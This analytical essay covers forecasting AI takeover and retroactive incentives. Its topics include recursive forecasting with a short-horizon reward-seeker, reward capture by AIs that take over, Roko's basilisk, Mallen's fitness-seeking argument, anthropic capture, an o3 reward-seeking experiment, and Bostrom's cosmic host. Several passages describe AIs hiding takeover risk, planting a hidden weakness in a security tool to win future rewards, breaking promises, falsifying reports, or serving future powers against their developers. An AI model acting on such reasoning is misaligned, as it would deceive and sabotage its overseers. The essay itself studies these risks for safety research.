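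On Salib's question, Anthropic's models were the most opposed to becoming more self-improving. Google's Gemini 2.5 models favoured it, while Gemini 3 Pro was neutral. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning included the risk that an AI rewriting its own code might become misaligned. This resembles Salib's argument, but the model was presumably trained on many discussions of AI safety, and it may have repeated a familiar worry without having any stake in the answer.

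The answers are weak evidence of what a model would approve if it had the power to decide. Developers train models to give answers that people like, and these models' answers had no consequences for them. GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative and somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic, yet people widely criticised it for flattering its users. The scoring also depends on one person's idea of alignment, which counted a wish for autonomy as misaligned. The models are a year old, so the correlations may not apply to current models. A better test would give an agent real control over a change to its successor and compare its decision with its survey answer.

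### From one successor to a hundred

An AI planning for a successor must reason about a smarter agent, but it can have the successor's code, run it and test it. An abstract description may be enough, covering what the successor aims at and how it chooses its actions, but not which actions it will choose. In principle, this also works for a long chain of successors. If every AI in the chain approves only successors that are safe and that apply the same standard to their own successors, the first AI can trust the hundredth without knowing anything else about it.

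Mistakes add up, however. Suppose each approval has an independent 1% chance of letting through an AI with the wrong goals. After 69 approvals, the chance that every one was right is about 50%. A later AI is unlikely to correct a mistake, since by Salib's reasoning an AI with changed goals will try to keep them. If the chance of error instead halves with each generation, the chance that every approval is right never falls below about 98%. Later AIs should be better at checking, but they will also have more capable systems to check, so it's unclear whether the error rate would fall at all.

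Experience with short chains of successors gives some reason for caution. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's score on programming tests is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so they judge an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Researchers can build and test a coding agent's descendants, but they would need grounds for trusting a superintelligence before they ran it, because it might act against them.

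The hundredth AI is also a hypothetical superintelligence, because it will exist only if the earlier ones approve the designs that lead to it. The first AI can't inspect it and may not be able to imagine how it would work. The first AI's only protection against what the hundredth might do is the standard it passes on, so a longer chain makes a flaw in that standard more harmful but doesn't require the first AI to predict the last one's decisions in more detail.

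## Training an AI to forecast a future that other AIs may control

Someone who wants to know whether AIs will take over could ask an AI instead of working it out as Carlsmith did. That AI would also be an agent, with its own reasons for giving one answer over another. In April 2026 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they don't share their developers' aims, published *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for getting honest long-range forecasts from such an agent. Arun wrote it up, but the idea came mostly from a colleague, Alex Mallen. The proposal replaces one long-range forecast with a chain of short-range ones.

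### A forecaster that cares only about the near future

Arun imagines a model called Requiem, which in August 2032 beats the best human forecasters at predicting events a month ahead. Its users ask about an election on 7 November and get a polished, persuasive answer. Events soon contradict that answer, even on points where Requiem's short-range record suggests it should have been right.

The fault comes from how Requiem's developers trained it. They always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered, so they could check a forecast against events only if those events came within about a month. For longer forecasts, a second AI graded how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately, but its training on longer forecasts taught it to write answers that looked good to the second AI.

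The proposal assumes that Requiem is a reward-seeker with a short horizon, such as one that cares only about its current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share one reward. A score that arrives after the episode ends gives such a reward-seeker no reason to try. Requiem might behave the same way if it just liked telling people what they wanted to hear, but Arun says the proposal wouldn't help in that case.

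Some evidence suggests that training produces reward-seekers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. For a late snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's choices depend more on its beliefs about what graders wanted. The experiment didn't measure how far into the future the model cared about reward, so it supports only half of the proposal's assumption.

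### The chain from August to November

Arun's remedy is to ask Requiem each month what it will say the next month.

| Date | Question to Requiem | What developers compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your 7 October forecast of the election? | The 7 September answer |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | The 7 October answer |
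| 7 October | Who will win the election? | The result on 7 November |

Each answer is scored within about a month, and Requiem doesn't optimize for anything later. Honesty should give Requiem the best score, and working backward from the election shows why. In October, its score depends on the election, so it scores best by giving its real estimate of each candidate's chances. In September, it scores best by predicting that October estimate.

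Suppose that in September a debate is still to come, and Requiem thinks it equally likely that its October forecast for one candidate will be 80% or 40%. If developers penalise the square of the error, its best answer is the average, 60%. That is also Requiem's September estimate of the candidate's chance of winning. In general, if X is 1 when the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and E means the expected value given some evidence,

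E[ E[X | October evidence] | September evidence ] = E[X | September evidence]

The same step leads back to August, so the August answer should equal an honest three-month forecast.

Requiem's best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose it gave a 60% chance to an October forecast of 80% and a 40% chance to one of 30%. The average would again be 60%, and that would be its best answer if developers penalised the square of the difference. If they penalised the absolute difference instead, its best answer would be 80%.

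Arun argues that the September Requiem will predict the election rather than its own October mistakes, provided the October Requiem is at least as good at spotting those mistakes. The October Requiem scores worse for any mistake it can spot, so it will avoid the ones its earlier self could foresee. The real result at the end is essential, because without it Requiem could say 99% every month and match its next answer perfectly.

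### The temporal-difference update

The chain closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training AIs on tasks where the reward comes late. It uses the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. V(s) is the estimated value of a state, r is any reward received on the way, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far to move the estimate. In the election example, s is 7 August, s′ is 7 September, and V(s) and V(s′) are the two forecasts. No real result arrives between them, so r is 0, and later results count in full, so γ is 1. The update becomes

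V(August) ← V(August) + α[V(September) − V(August)]

If Requiem's forecast was 55% in August and 65% in September, an α of 0.1 moves the August forecast a tenth of the way toward September's, to 56%. The last forecast moves toward the election result instead.

Temporal-difference learning makes a system better at estimating. Arun assumes that Requiem can already forecast well and only needs a reason to try, so explaining the scoring to it might work before any training. But Requiem would have to believe the explanation. If it suspected it was in a test where nobody would ever compare its answers, it would go back to trying to look impressive.

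### How a small bias grows

Suppose Requiem also slightly prefers optimistic answers, and maximises

−(p − m)² + 0.1p

where p is the probability it gives for a good result and m is what it expects developers to compare p with, on average. The best choice is p = m + 0.05. If the true chance is 60%, Requiem says 65% in October. In September it expects 65% and adds another five points, making 70%, and in August it says 75%. With weekly links the same three months would need 13 forecasts, and the bias would be enough to push the first answer to 100%. Shorter steps suit a more short-sighted AI, but they give a bias of this kind more chances to grow.

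Arun notes that the bias grows exponentially instead if Requiem expects a logarithmic score, one based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With a weight of 0.5 on optimism, three links turn a true 1% into roughly 2%, then 4%, then 7%. Not every error builds up like this. If Requiem is simply bad at judging elections, its October forecast will be poor, but the earlier forecasts need not add to the error.

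Training should also correct the bias, because developers would notice that each answer tends to be five points higher than the next. If news typically moves a forecast by ten points a month, they would need about 16 questions to detect this with reasonable confidence. The October answer is harder to correct because it can only be checked against a win or a loss, so detecting a five-point bias would take nearly 400 questions.

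### What people have tested

Arun reports no experiments on the proposal, so nobody has shown that the chain makes a reward-seeker forecast honestly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) had already suggested training a model's earlier forecast towards its later one when the real outcome isn't yet known, but warned that the later forecast may be too noisy to help. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) provides some evidence for that concern. Small models were often worse at revising their forecasts in the right direction when they saw all the news on a question in order than when they saw only the latest item. Those models were far weaker than current ones.

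For many questions, developers could avoid the chain by using events that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on such events, showing it only what people knew at the time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses this method with questions such as whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model gets news up to 15 January, and a separate system finds the answer in later reports, so developers can score a long-range forecast immediately.

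This seems the better method for elections and tariffs, as long as the model treats real questions like replayed ones. A reward-seeking model that noticed the difference might try hard only on the replays. No archive contains an AI takeover, so the model would have nothing closely similar to train on. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers a way to test the chain without waiting months, since it lets an agent forecast the same past event on several dates, with more evidence each time.

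### When the AIs in the forecast control the score

The chain relies on someone giving the final reward honestly. Suppose the question is whether AIs will take control of the world by November. If they do, they may also control the computers that score the forecast. Arun calls this reward signal capture.

Suppose the October forecaster thinks a takeover has a 30% chance. Under honest scoring, its best answer would be 30%. But if it expects AIs that have taken over to give top marks to any forecaster that kept people calm, an answer of 0% would get the best score either way, from people if no takeover happens and from the AIs if one does. So the forecaster says 0%, and would say the same if it thought the chance was 90%.

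In September, Requiem correctly predicts an answer of 0%, and in August it predicts that September answer. Each answer matches the next, so developers see no errors. Although each forecaster's goal extends only to the following month, the August answer depends on the preferences of a superintelligence that may never exist.

The forecaster also needs a fairly detailed model of that superintelligence. Instrumental convergence suggests that such an AI would want power, but the forecaster still has to guess how it would score one particular answer. The AI might prefer accuracy, or it might see no point in scoring old forecasts at all, because the incentive would be retroactive. Developers couldn't tell which guess the forecaster had made, so they couldn't correct for it.

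Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that developers are confident will resolve well before any takeover. A small margin isn't enough, because AIs that took over the day after an election could still change the reward for a forecast about it. Arun suggests a margin at least as long as the forecaster looks ahead, which is a month for Requiem. Developers could also ask about early warning signs, such as the first failures of the safeguards that keep AIs under control, if these would appear long enough before a takeover.

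This restriction is sensible but partly circular. To know that a question is safe to ask, developers need an independent idea of when a takeover might happen, and the chain can't provide one. Someone who agrees with Christiano that there is a substantial risk of takeover within a year could hardly be confident that a question resolving in twelve months is safe to ask.

Even when people keep control of the rewards, they may measure the wrong thing. Arun gives the example of asking an AI which method of checking other AIs for hidden aims will work best. Developers would have to test the methods on models they had deliberately made misaligned. The AI making the forecast would then have a reason to recommend whichever method does well on those models, even if that method would miss a real case.

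### Predicting what a superintelligence would write

A superintelligence can also affect a forecaster that doesn't care about reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers language models that only predict what text is likely to follow a given starting text. A user could give such a model the title page of a future paper that solves AI alignment and ask it to continue. The model would then have to infer who probably wrote the paper.

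They point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 but from a machine by 2022. Similarly, the better the research someone asks the model for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author, which might be trying to manipulate its readers.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to a hostile superintelligence existing next year, and such an AI would certainly publish a paper that looked like a solution. If no such AI exists, the model assigns a 0.1% chance to people publishing one. When the user asks for the paper, the model has about a 91% chance of imitating the superintelligence. If the user asks for a more ordinary paper, which people have a 50% chance of writing, that figure falls to about 2%.

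By Vinge's principle, a weaker model couldn't reproduce the superintelligence's text exactly. Hubinger and colleagues think the model's best guess could still be dangerous, much as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence. This could happen even if the training data contains no examples of such an AI, as long as the model understands that one could exist.

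Their main remedy is to ask only for what people could plausibly produce, in situations where powerful AIs are unlikely. A user might, for example, describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This can't reduce the risk below the probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligence already existing, since that AI could have faked the whole description. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to forecast a takeover, because the imagined world leaves out the AIs they are asking about.

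The two problems need different solutions. Requiem gives a false answer because it expects to be rewarded for doing so, while the pure predictor may be perfectly accurate about what a hostile AI would write. The 2023 analysis also fits current models less well than it fit the models of its time, because developers now do much more training with rewards. Hubinger and colleagues said that their methods wouldn't apply if such training turned a predictor into something else, and the o3 results suggest that it can.

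### Forecasts that make themselves true

Both kinds of forecaster can change the events they predict. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that it can't risk being the only slow one, so it speeds up, and the forecast turns out to be accurate largely because the companies read it.

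A forecast of caution might have come true in the same way. Suppose the companies would stay cautious with a probability of 5% if the system said 5%, and 80% if it said 80%. Either forecast would match the true probability once the companies had read it. The expected squared error of such a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.16 at 80%. A system that picked its forecast to get the best score would say 5%, making a race likely, because the result would be easier to predict.

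Hubinger and colleagues worried about this general pull towards predictable worlds, which aren't always good ones. They considered asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but were pessimistic about this, partly because other AIs might anticipate the answer and act on it. Heitzig (2026) adds a simpler objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Someone who asks for a forecast will read it, so a forecast that assumes nobody does may be wrong about the actual world.

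Heitzig would let forecasts influence people but stop the AI from choosing among self-fulfilling ones. In his example, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number correct, so an AI that picked one would be making a decision about her company. Heitzig's system instead reports a range set by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the company's chance of success if the system gave no answer. The other is the number the system would settle on if it kept announcing a forecast and correcting it for people's reactions. If the founder had a 40% chance without a forecast, and people's reactions pushed the number down to 10%, the system would report 10–40%.

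That range omits 0.8 and 0.9, although a forecast of either would also come true. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every number that would come true, but here it would give a range at least as wide as 10–90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. Ranges are also hard to score in a way that rewards honesty, so the method doesn't fit easily into Arun's chain.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

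*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor designed not to become a reward-seeker. It learns to estimate how likely statements are, given a fixed set of data, and its training never depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The data also separate claims from facts, so a threat in a news story is recorded as "this person said this on this date". The predictor is meant to explain why people say such things without learning to act like them.

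Separate software withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much. A predictor with a hidden aim would therefore have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, assuming that these predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training favours them.

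This design would remove the cause of Arun's problem. The predictor gets no score after the event, so AIs that took over would have no reward to offer it. But Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the system that separates claims from facts but no finished method for building it, and their proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data. To answer a question about takeover, the predictor would still have to estimate what future AIs would do from data that contain no example of a takeover.

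## A future AI that rewards or punishes the past

Arun's forecaster hid the danger of a takeover because it expected top marks from AIs that might one day be in charge. Such a mark would be a retroactive incentive, which is a reward or punishment that someone gives for past behaviour after gaining power. A user of an internet forum had applied the idea to people long before anyone worried about it in forecasting systems.

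### Roko's basilisk

The forum was Less Wrong, a community blog on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded, and the user, Roko, posted his argument in 2010. Readers came to call it Roko's basilisk. In science fiction, as *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) says, a basilisk is an idea or image that kills by exploiting flaws in the human mind. Roko's argument seems to endanger only the people who have understood it. Its steps are roughly these:

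1. People will probably build a superintelligence one day.
2. If things go well, it will be benevolent and will prevent a vast amount of death and suffering.
3. It would therefore prefer that people had built it sooner.
4. Some people alive now can foresee this and could speed up the work with money or labour.
5. They would help more if they expected the AI to punish them for not helping.
6. So the AI will adopt a policy of punishing anyone who foresaw it and did not help.
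7. If those people have died by then, it can make copies of them and punish the copies.
8. So anyone who has followed the argument should help, to avoid the punishment.

The first step is an ordinary forecast. The second and third need only a coarse model. The third also applies to many AIs besides benevolent ones, since an agent with almost any goal would make more progress towards it by starting earlier. The fourth and fifth steps are about people.

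Most AIs with goals would wish they had existed sooner, but step 6 depends on one imagined AI's policy of punishing these particular people for this particular omission. To predict that policy, a forecaster has to know how the AI makes decisions, what it thinks people in 2010 could have foreseen, and how a benevolent system weighs torture against an earlier start. Step 7 adds a view of personal identity on which a person should fear what happens to a copy of them as if it would happen to them.

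Yudkowsky yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post, then banned discussion of the subject on the site for several years. Many people concluded that he believed the argument. He has since said they misread him, and that he was shocked that someone who thought he had found a dangerous idea would promptly publish it. *Roko's basilisk*, an entry in a wiki critical of Less Wrong, reports Yudkowsky's later view that the deletion was "a huge mistake" and that the basilisk's probability is "~0". According to the entry, some people on the site took the argument seriously, and Roko came to wish he had never learned of the ideas behind it. But *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* stresses that other Less Wrong users did not generally accept Roko's argument.

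### Why punish anyone once the past is fixed?

Once the AI exists, nobody can make it exist sooner, so punishing people would use up resources without changing anything about its creation. Courts also punish people for things they can no longer undo, but partly to deter future offenders, and the AI would have none to deter, at least where its own creation is concerned.

A defender of the argument can reply that the AI might choose a policy instead of judging each act separately. Some agents, like the ones in Demski and colleagues' theorem, do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent might carry out a punishment that no longer helps, because being disposed to punish would have helped earlier. This would be acausal influence, in which agents that never interact affect each other through their reasoning about each other.

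Even for such an agent, the policy pays only if

(h₁ − h₀) × B > c

where h₁ is the chance that a person helps if the AI really would punish them, h₀ is the chance that they help if it would not, B is what their help is worth to the AI, and c is the expected cost of carrying out the punishments. Frightening people is not enough to satisfy this. The fear has to depend on what the AI will actually do.

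Suppose that people who expect punishment always help, that nobody else does, and that people guess the AI's policy correctly 51% of the time. Then the chance of help is 51% if the AI punishes (h₁) and 49% if it doesn't (h₀), a difference of only two percentage points. If people's guesses have no connection with the AI's actual policy, the difference is zero, and the AI does best by accepting whatever help people gave out of fear and punishing nobody.

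The two FairBots could cooperate because each could work out from the other's code what it would do. Nobody in 2010 could do the same with a superintelligence, because no one had designed one. Vinge's principle still allows people to predict some of a smarter agent's decisions, but the decision to reward or punish the past depends on a subtle detail of how the AI reasons about people who reason about it. Neither I. J. Good's intelligence explosion nor instrumental convergence helps predict that decision.

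### AIs with the opposite demands

Roko's basilisk is an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. The argument for helping it resembles Pascal's wager, which says people should believe in God because the possible rewards and punishments are so large. Critics of the wager answer that other gods might punish that belief. Similarly, people can also imagine an AI that punishes those who did help, perhaps for rushing a dangerous technology.

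Suppose either AI would inflict a million units of harm. If the first has a probability of three in a billion and the second two in a billion, helping reduces expected harm by a thousandth of a unit. If the probabilities are swapped, helping increases it by the same amount. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small well enough to know which is larger, so nobody can use the argument to decide whether to help.

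The probabilities need not be equal. An AI owes its existence to the people who helped build it, which might make an AI that favours helpers a little more likely. But people who want a benevolent AI have a strong reason not to build one that tortures its reluctant supporters. If donors expected that policy, some would stop giving. In that case, h₁ would be lower than h₀, and the policy would delay the AI's creation.

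### Refusing to give in

Yudkowsky's answer, as *Roko's basilisk* reports it, is that rational agents ignore blackmail. The reasoning works for ordinary threats too. If a target gives in with probability y, and the threatener must punish every refusal to stay credible, making the threat is worthwhile when

y × B > (1 − y) × c

If B is 10 and c is 1, the threat is worth making when the target gives in more than one time in 11. The threatener only loses by threatening someone who always refuses, so a firm policy of refusal removes the reason for the threat.

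This doesn't protect anyone from a threatener who can't see that the target will refuse, or who has already committed to punishing refusal regardless of the consequences. That is a real worry in a kidnapping, but it matters less for the basilisk, because the basilisk argument depends on the AI understanding people who lived before it well enough to influence them. An AI that understood them that well could also tell who would have refused. If it didn't, it would have little reason to think its threat would work.

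### Mallen's argument about reward-seekers

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research made a related argument in May 2026 in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which concerns AIs that want to do well in training or evaluation, including reward-seekers. Satisfying many of these AIs would take very few resources. A reward-seeker might want only a high number in a computer, which whoever ends up in power could easily supply.

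Mallen therefore expects that whoever holds power later will spend at least a little on rewarding AIs whose past behaviour they approve of. An AI that anticipates this might start serving a party that never contacts it, and might work against its developers if it thinks they will lose power. Mallen calls this "plausible (though quite uncertain)". The temptation would probably be most noticeable in high-stakes work, where an AI could easily think of several parties that would want to influence its decision.

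In the formula above, c is much smaller in Mallen's case than in Roko's, because changing a stored score takes far fewer resources than recreating and torturing a dead person. Even a slight influence on past AIs could therefore justify changing the score. An AI may also predict other AIs better than a person in 2010 could. But the party in power still gains nothing directly by rewarding help it has already received. It would need some other reason, such as a policy of returning favors or a wish to look trustworthy to AIs it still has to deal with. Such a reason is more plausible when c is small.

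The argument also applies only to AIs that care about rewards that arrive much later. Requiem, which cares only about the next month or so, would ignore a reward ten years away. Redwood Research's earlier essay on fitness-seekers notes that those with longer horizons might in practice behave like schemers because they expect future AIs to take over and reward them. Schemers are AIs that play along in training for the sake of long-term aims.

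### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI is writing a security tool for its developers. It earns 10 points now if it does the job honestly. It could instead leave a hidden weakness that would help some later AI gain power. The developers would have a 5% chance of noticing and awarding nothing, so the expected reward now for this option is 9.5 points.

The AI also thinks about who will be in charge in ten years, which its own choice is too small to affect. It gives its developers a 70% chance, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they would then add 10 points for honest past work. It gives a misaligned AI the other 30%, with a 10% chance that this AI would pay 100 points for the weakness. All these numbers are invented. The expected rewards are

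- honest tool: 10 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 11.4
- weakened tool: 9.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 12.5

so the AI leaves the weakness in. If it thought the misaligned AI had only a 5% chance of paying, the weakened tool would be worth 11 points and the AI would do honest work. The tipping point is about 6.3%. A small change in a guess about an agent that may never exist therefore decides whether the tool is safe.

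The developers have an advantage because they can talk to the AI now. If they convinced it that they were 90% likely to give the later bonus, honest work would be worth 16.3 points. But a rival could offer more points too, since points take almost no resources to give. If the AI wants as many points as possible, with no upper limit, tiny probabilities of enormous rewards could then outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's wager. An AI that only wants full marks would be easier for its developers to satisfy.

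Forecasting the outcome of this example requires predicting who will hold power and what, if anything, the winner would reward. A coarse model might be enough for the first question, which is the sort Carlsmith and Christiano try to answer. The second requires the same kind of detail as predicting the basilisk's policy, and there may be several possible winners with conflicting wishes. The AI's problem is still somewhat easier than Roko's, because the likely winners are systems and institutions that people are building or running now, rather than every AI that someone could imagine.

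### Anthropic capture

Mallen mentions anthropic capture as a second way a future party could influence an earlier AI. The party makes the AI think it may be a simulated copy that the party is running. This could work even on an AI that cares only about immediate reward. Such an AI might believe that a future AI that took over is simulating it and rewarding it right now for helping with the takeover, a speculation Redwood Research credits to Carlsmith.

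Suppose a future superintelligence runs N copies of an AI in the situation that the original once faced. Each copy sees exactly what the original saw, so none of them can tell which it is. If the AI gives equal weight to being each of the N + 1, its chance of being a simulation is

N / (N + 1)

With one simulated copy, the chance of being a copy is 50%. With nine it is 90%, and with 999 it is 99.9%. The original would then behave mainly to please the simulator, even though nobody is simulating it.

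The formula assumes that the AI should spread its belief evenly over all the minds it might be. It also assumes that the AI is sure the copies will exist, which it couldn't be. Suppose the AI gives a 1% chance to a future in which someone runs 999 copies, and otherwise expects none. One method keeps the 1% and divides it among the minds in that future, so the AI's chance of being a copy is 0.01 × 999/1,000, or about 1%. Another method weights each possible future by the number of minds in the AI's position, so the chance is 0.01 × 999 / (0.01 × 999 + 1), or about 91%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and an AI's behaviour could depend on which one it learned.

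Copying an AI is more realistic than copying a human who read Roko's post. Developers save models as files and log what the models saw, so a future AI with both could recreate a moment exactly. But developers already run their own copies in training episodes that look like real use, and each of these episodes gives a model some reason to act as though it is in training. If developers run a million such episodes and a future superintelligence runs a thousand, an AI that weighs them all equally would estimate about a 0.1% chance that it is one of the superintelligence's copies. A superintelligence with enough computing power could run enough copies to reverse that ratio, if it had a reason to.

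### How OpenAI and Apollo Research measured reward-seeking

Mallen's argument needs AIs that change their behaviour according to who they think will reward them. The experiment on o3 by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, shows that some models do this for a grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the measure as

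grader gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

where R is how often the model does f. In the honesty test, f was breaking a promise to finish the task. The late snapshot's gap was 78 percentage points, and the early one's was 16. The late snapshot also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying regulatory reports.

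A model told only that the grader likes some style might assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The documents rule out that explanation by giving the grader and the users opposing preferences. The team planted these beliefs through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe such a statement or might recognise it as a test.

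Most of the experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The invented documents attributed preferences to the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The researchers trained 144 altered copies of o3, 36 from each of four snapshots, and ran them on 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew as o3's training went on. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two of the other parties, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made o3 more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

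Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The measure mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on three of four kinds of task. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

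These results come from short tasks, and the upward trend comes from one training run of a model that is now old. Planting the beliefs may also have changed the models in other ways. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the snapshot had before it read any documents, perhaps because the documents repeatedly mentioned honesty. Even with these limitations, the late snapshot's 78-point gap is hard to dismiss.

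### From a present grader to a future superintelligence

The grader in these experiments was familiar to o3 because a similar process had scored the model's work throughout training. The documents also stated the grader's preferences explicitly. To respond to the incentives Mallen describes, a model would have to think of the future party unprompted, estimate its chance of gaining power, guess what behavior it would reward, and care about receiving that reward, possibly years later. Højmark and colleagues tested none of these steps.

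Like a future superintelligence, the EU law had played no part in grading the model, and o3's training made the model no more inclined to follow the law. This suggests that training on rewards teaches a model to please whoever has actually been grading it. But the model may instead have learned to please whoever controls its reward, which would include a superintelligence that later gained that control. The same method could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could write documents in which a future power retroactively rewards one coding style while the developers prefer another, then see which style the model uses.

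Models sometimes think about graders that nobody has mentioned. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is still very different from reasoning about a superintelligence in another decade. An AI working where no one grades it is more worrying, because its usual target is missing and its behavior is hard to predict. It might act as though it were still in training, or look for someone else who could reward it.

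A model's reason for wanting reward also matters. The measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval now to achieve something else later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same team, suggests that the second kind may be harder to align. Such a model would also respond differently to a retroactive reward, because a higher score for finished work would matter to it only if the score advanced its other aim.

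### Training AIs to respond only to their developers

Mallen would try to train AIs to respond only to incentives that their developers administer. In one version, developers train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical, each with a reward function designed by different people. They then deploy only the copy trained on their own rewards. That copy would have learned to follow their rewards even though, as far as it could tell, someone else might have been giving them. Developers could also write the rule into the document that sets out how the AI should behave, or have the AI practise it in hypothetical cases.

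This remedy is narrower than designing an AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences. The AI could still consider what a future power might want, as a forecaster of AI risk would have to, but it shouldn't act for the sake of any reward that power might give.

Developers could also give a reward-seeker most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, which would leave a rival less to offer. A third idea is to make the AI more confident that its developers will stay in control. Mallen has doubts about doing this by giving the AI false beliefs, because an AI that was wrong about who was likely to hold power would give worse strategic advice.

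The training proposal may run into a problem that Højmark and colleagues raise about alignment training in general. Training can change a reward-seeker's beliefs about who controls its rewards without changing its desire for them. An AI that had learned only that its developers control the rewards in situations like those in training would pass every test they gave it, but would serve someone else if it became convinced that the developers were about to lose control.

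## Bostrom's cosmic host, and how language models respond to it

The future powers in Mallen's argument would be systems or institutions that originated on Earth. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that anyone planning to build a superintelligence should also consider superintelligences that people did not build and may never meet. This draft is the clearest example of planning for AI on Earth leading to reasoning about distant superintelligences.

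Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity, or group of entities, whose preferences and agreements dominate across everything that exists. He thinks one probably exists, because we may live in a simulation, the universe or a wider multiverse may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, or some religion may be right about a god. He also counts superintelligences that people build later.

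### From building one AI to considering the others

A civilisation too far away to exchange signals with us can't help or harm us directly, so most people working on AI would reasonably ignore it if they knew only that it existed. Bostrom adds two claims that connect it with us.

The cosmic host may care what happens in places it doesn't control. Its members might be benevolent, or they might have a practical interest. For example, member B might predict what a person here will do and treat member A's interests better or worse depending on the prediction. A would then have a reason to want that person to act in a certain way.

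The other is that the host may influence places it can't reach. Suppose people here care about beings in a distant galaxy that a member of the host controls. That member could choose to treat those beings well only if it predicts that people here would respect its wishes. People who understood this would have a reason to respect them, even though no signal had ever passed between the two. This is acausal influence again, but it works through what people already care about rather than by rewarding or punishing them personally.

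The host's influence could also become direct if we meet a more advanced civilisation, if a simulator that now chooses not to interfere starts to do so, or if people build a superintelligence that joins the host.

At present, the host's wishes would have little effect on Earth. People don't know what the host wants, often wouldn't care, and can change almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out what the host wanted and understanding any reasons to comply, and it could reshape a much larger region. Its designers may therefore determine how far the host's wishes are followed in that region for a very long time. Bostrom compares the designers to parents, who have reasons to raise their children to be good citizens as well as happy.

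Bostrom wants a superintelligence to become a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates, respects the host's norms and contributes something to other members. It might still be free to use a share of its resources as it liked, and have some say in the norms. But he thinks it shouldn't decide for itself how much say it gets. The host might give one vote to each civilisation, or one to each joule of free energy, or extra votes to whoever arrived first, and an AI that thought one person, one vote was fairer should not insist on it.

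This reasoning is valid but incomplete. If the host exists, has norms and can affect things we care about, the design of a superintelligence probably matters to it more than anything people have done before, but a designer still has to know which design the host would prefer.

### What would the host want?

Bostrom largely leaves that question to the superintelligence, which should be better at answering it. The designers need only a coarse model. He expects hosts with very different values to prefer a cooperative newcomer to a quarrelsome one, much as agents with different goals may all find resources useful. An AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. That limits the harm that building such an AI could do to the host, but it doesn't protect people who had come to depend on the AI.

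Bostrom also thinks the host would prefer an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100, while an agent that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent because the expected number is the same. An AI with modest wants should be easier to live alongside, so if badly aligned AIs tend to want endless resources, the host may hope we solve alignment.

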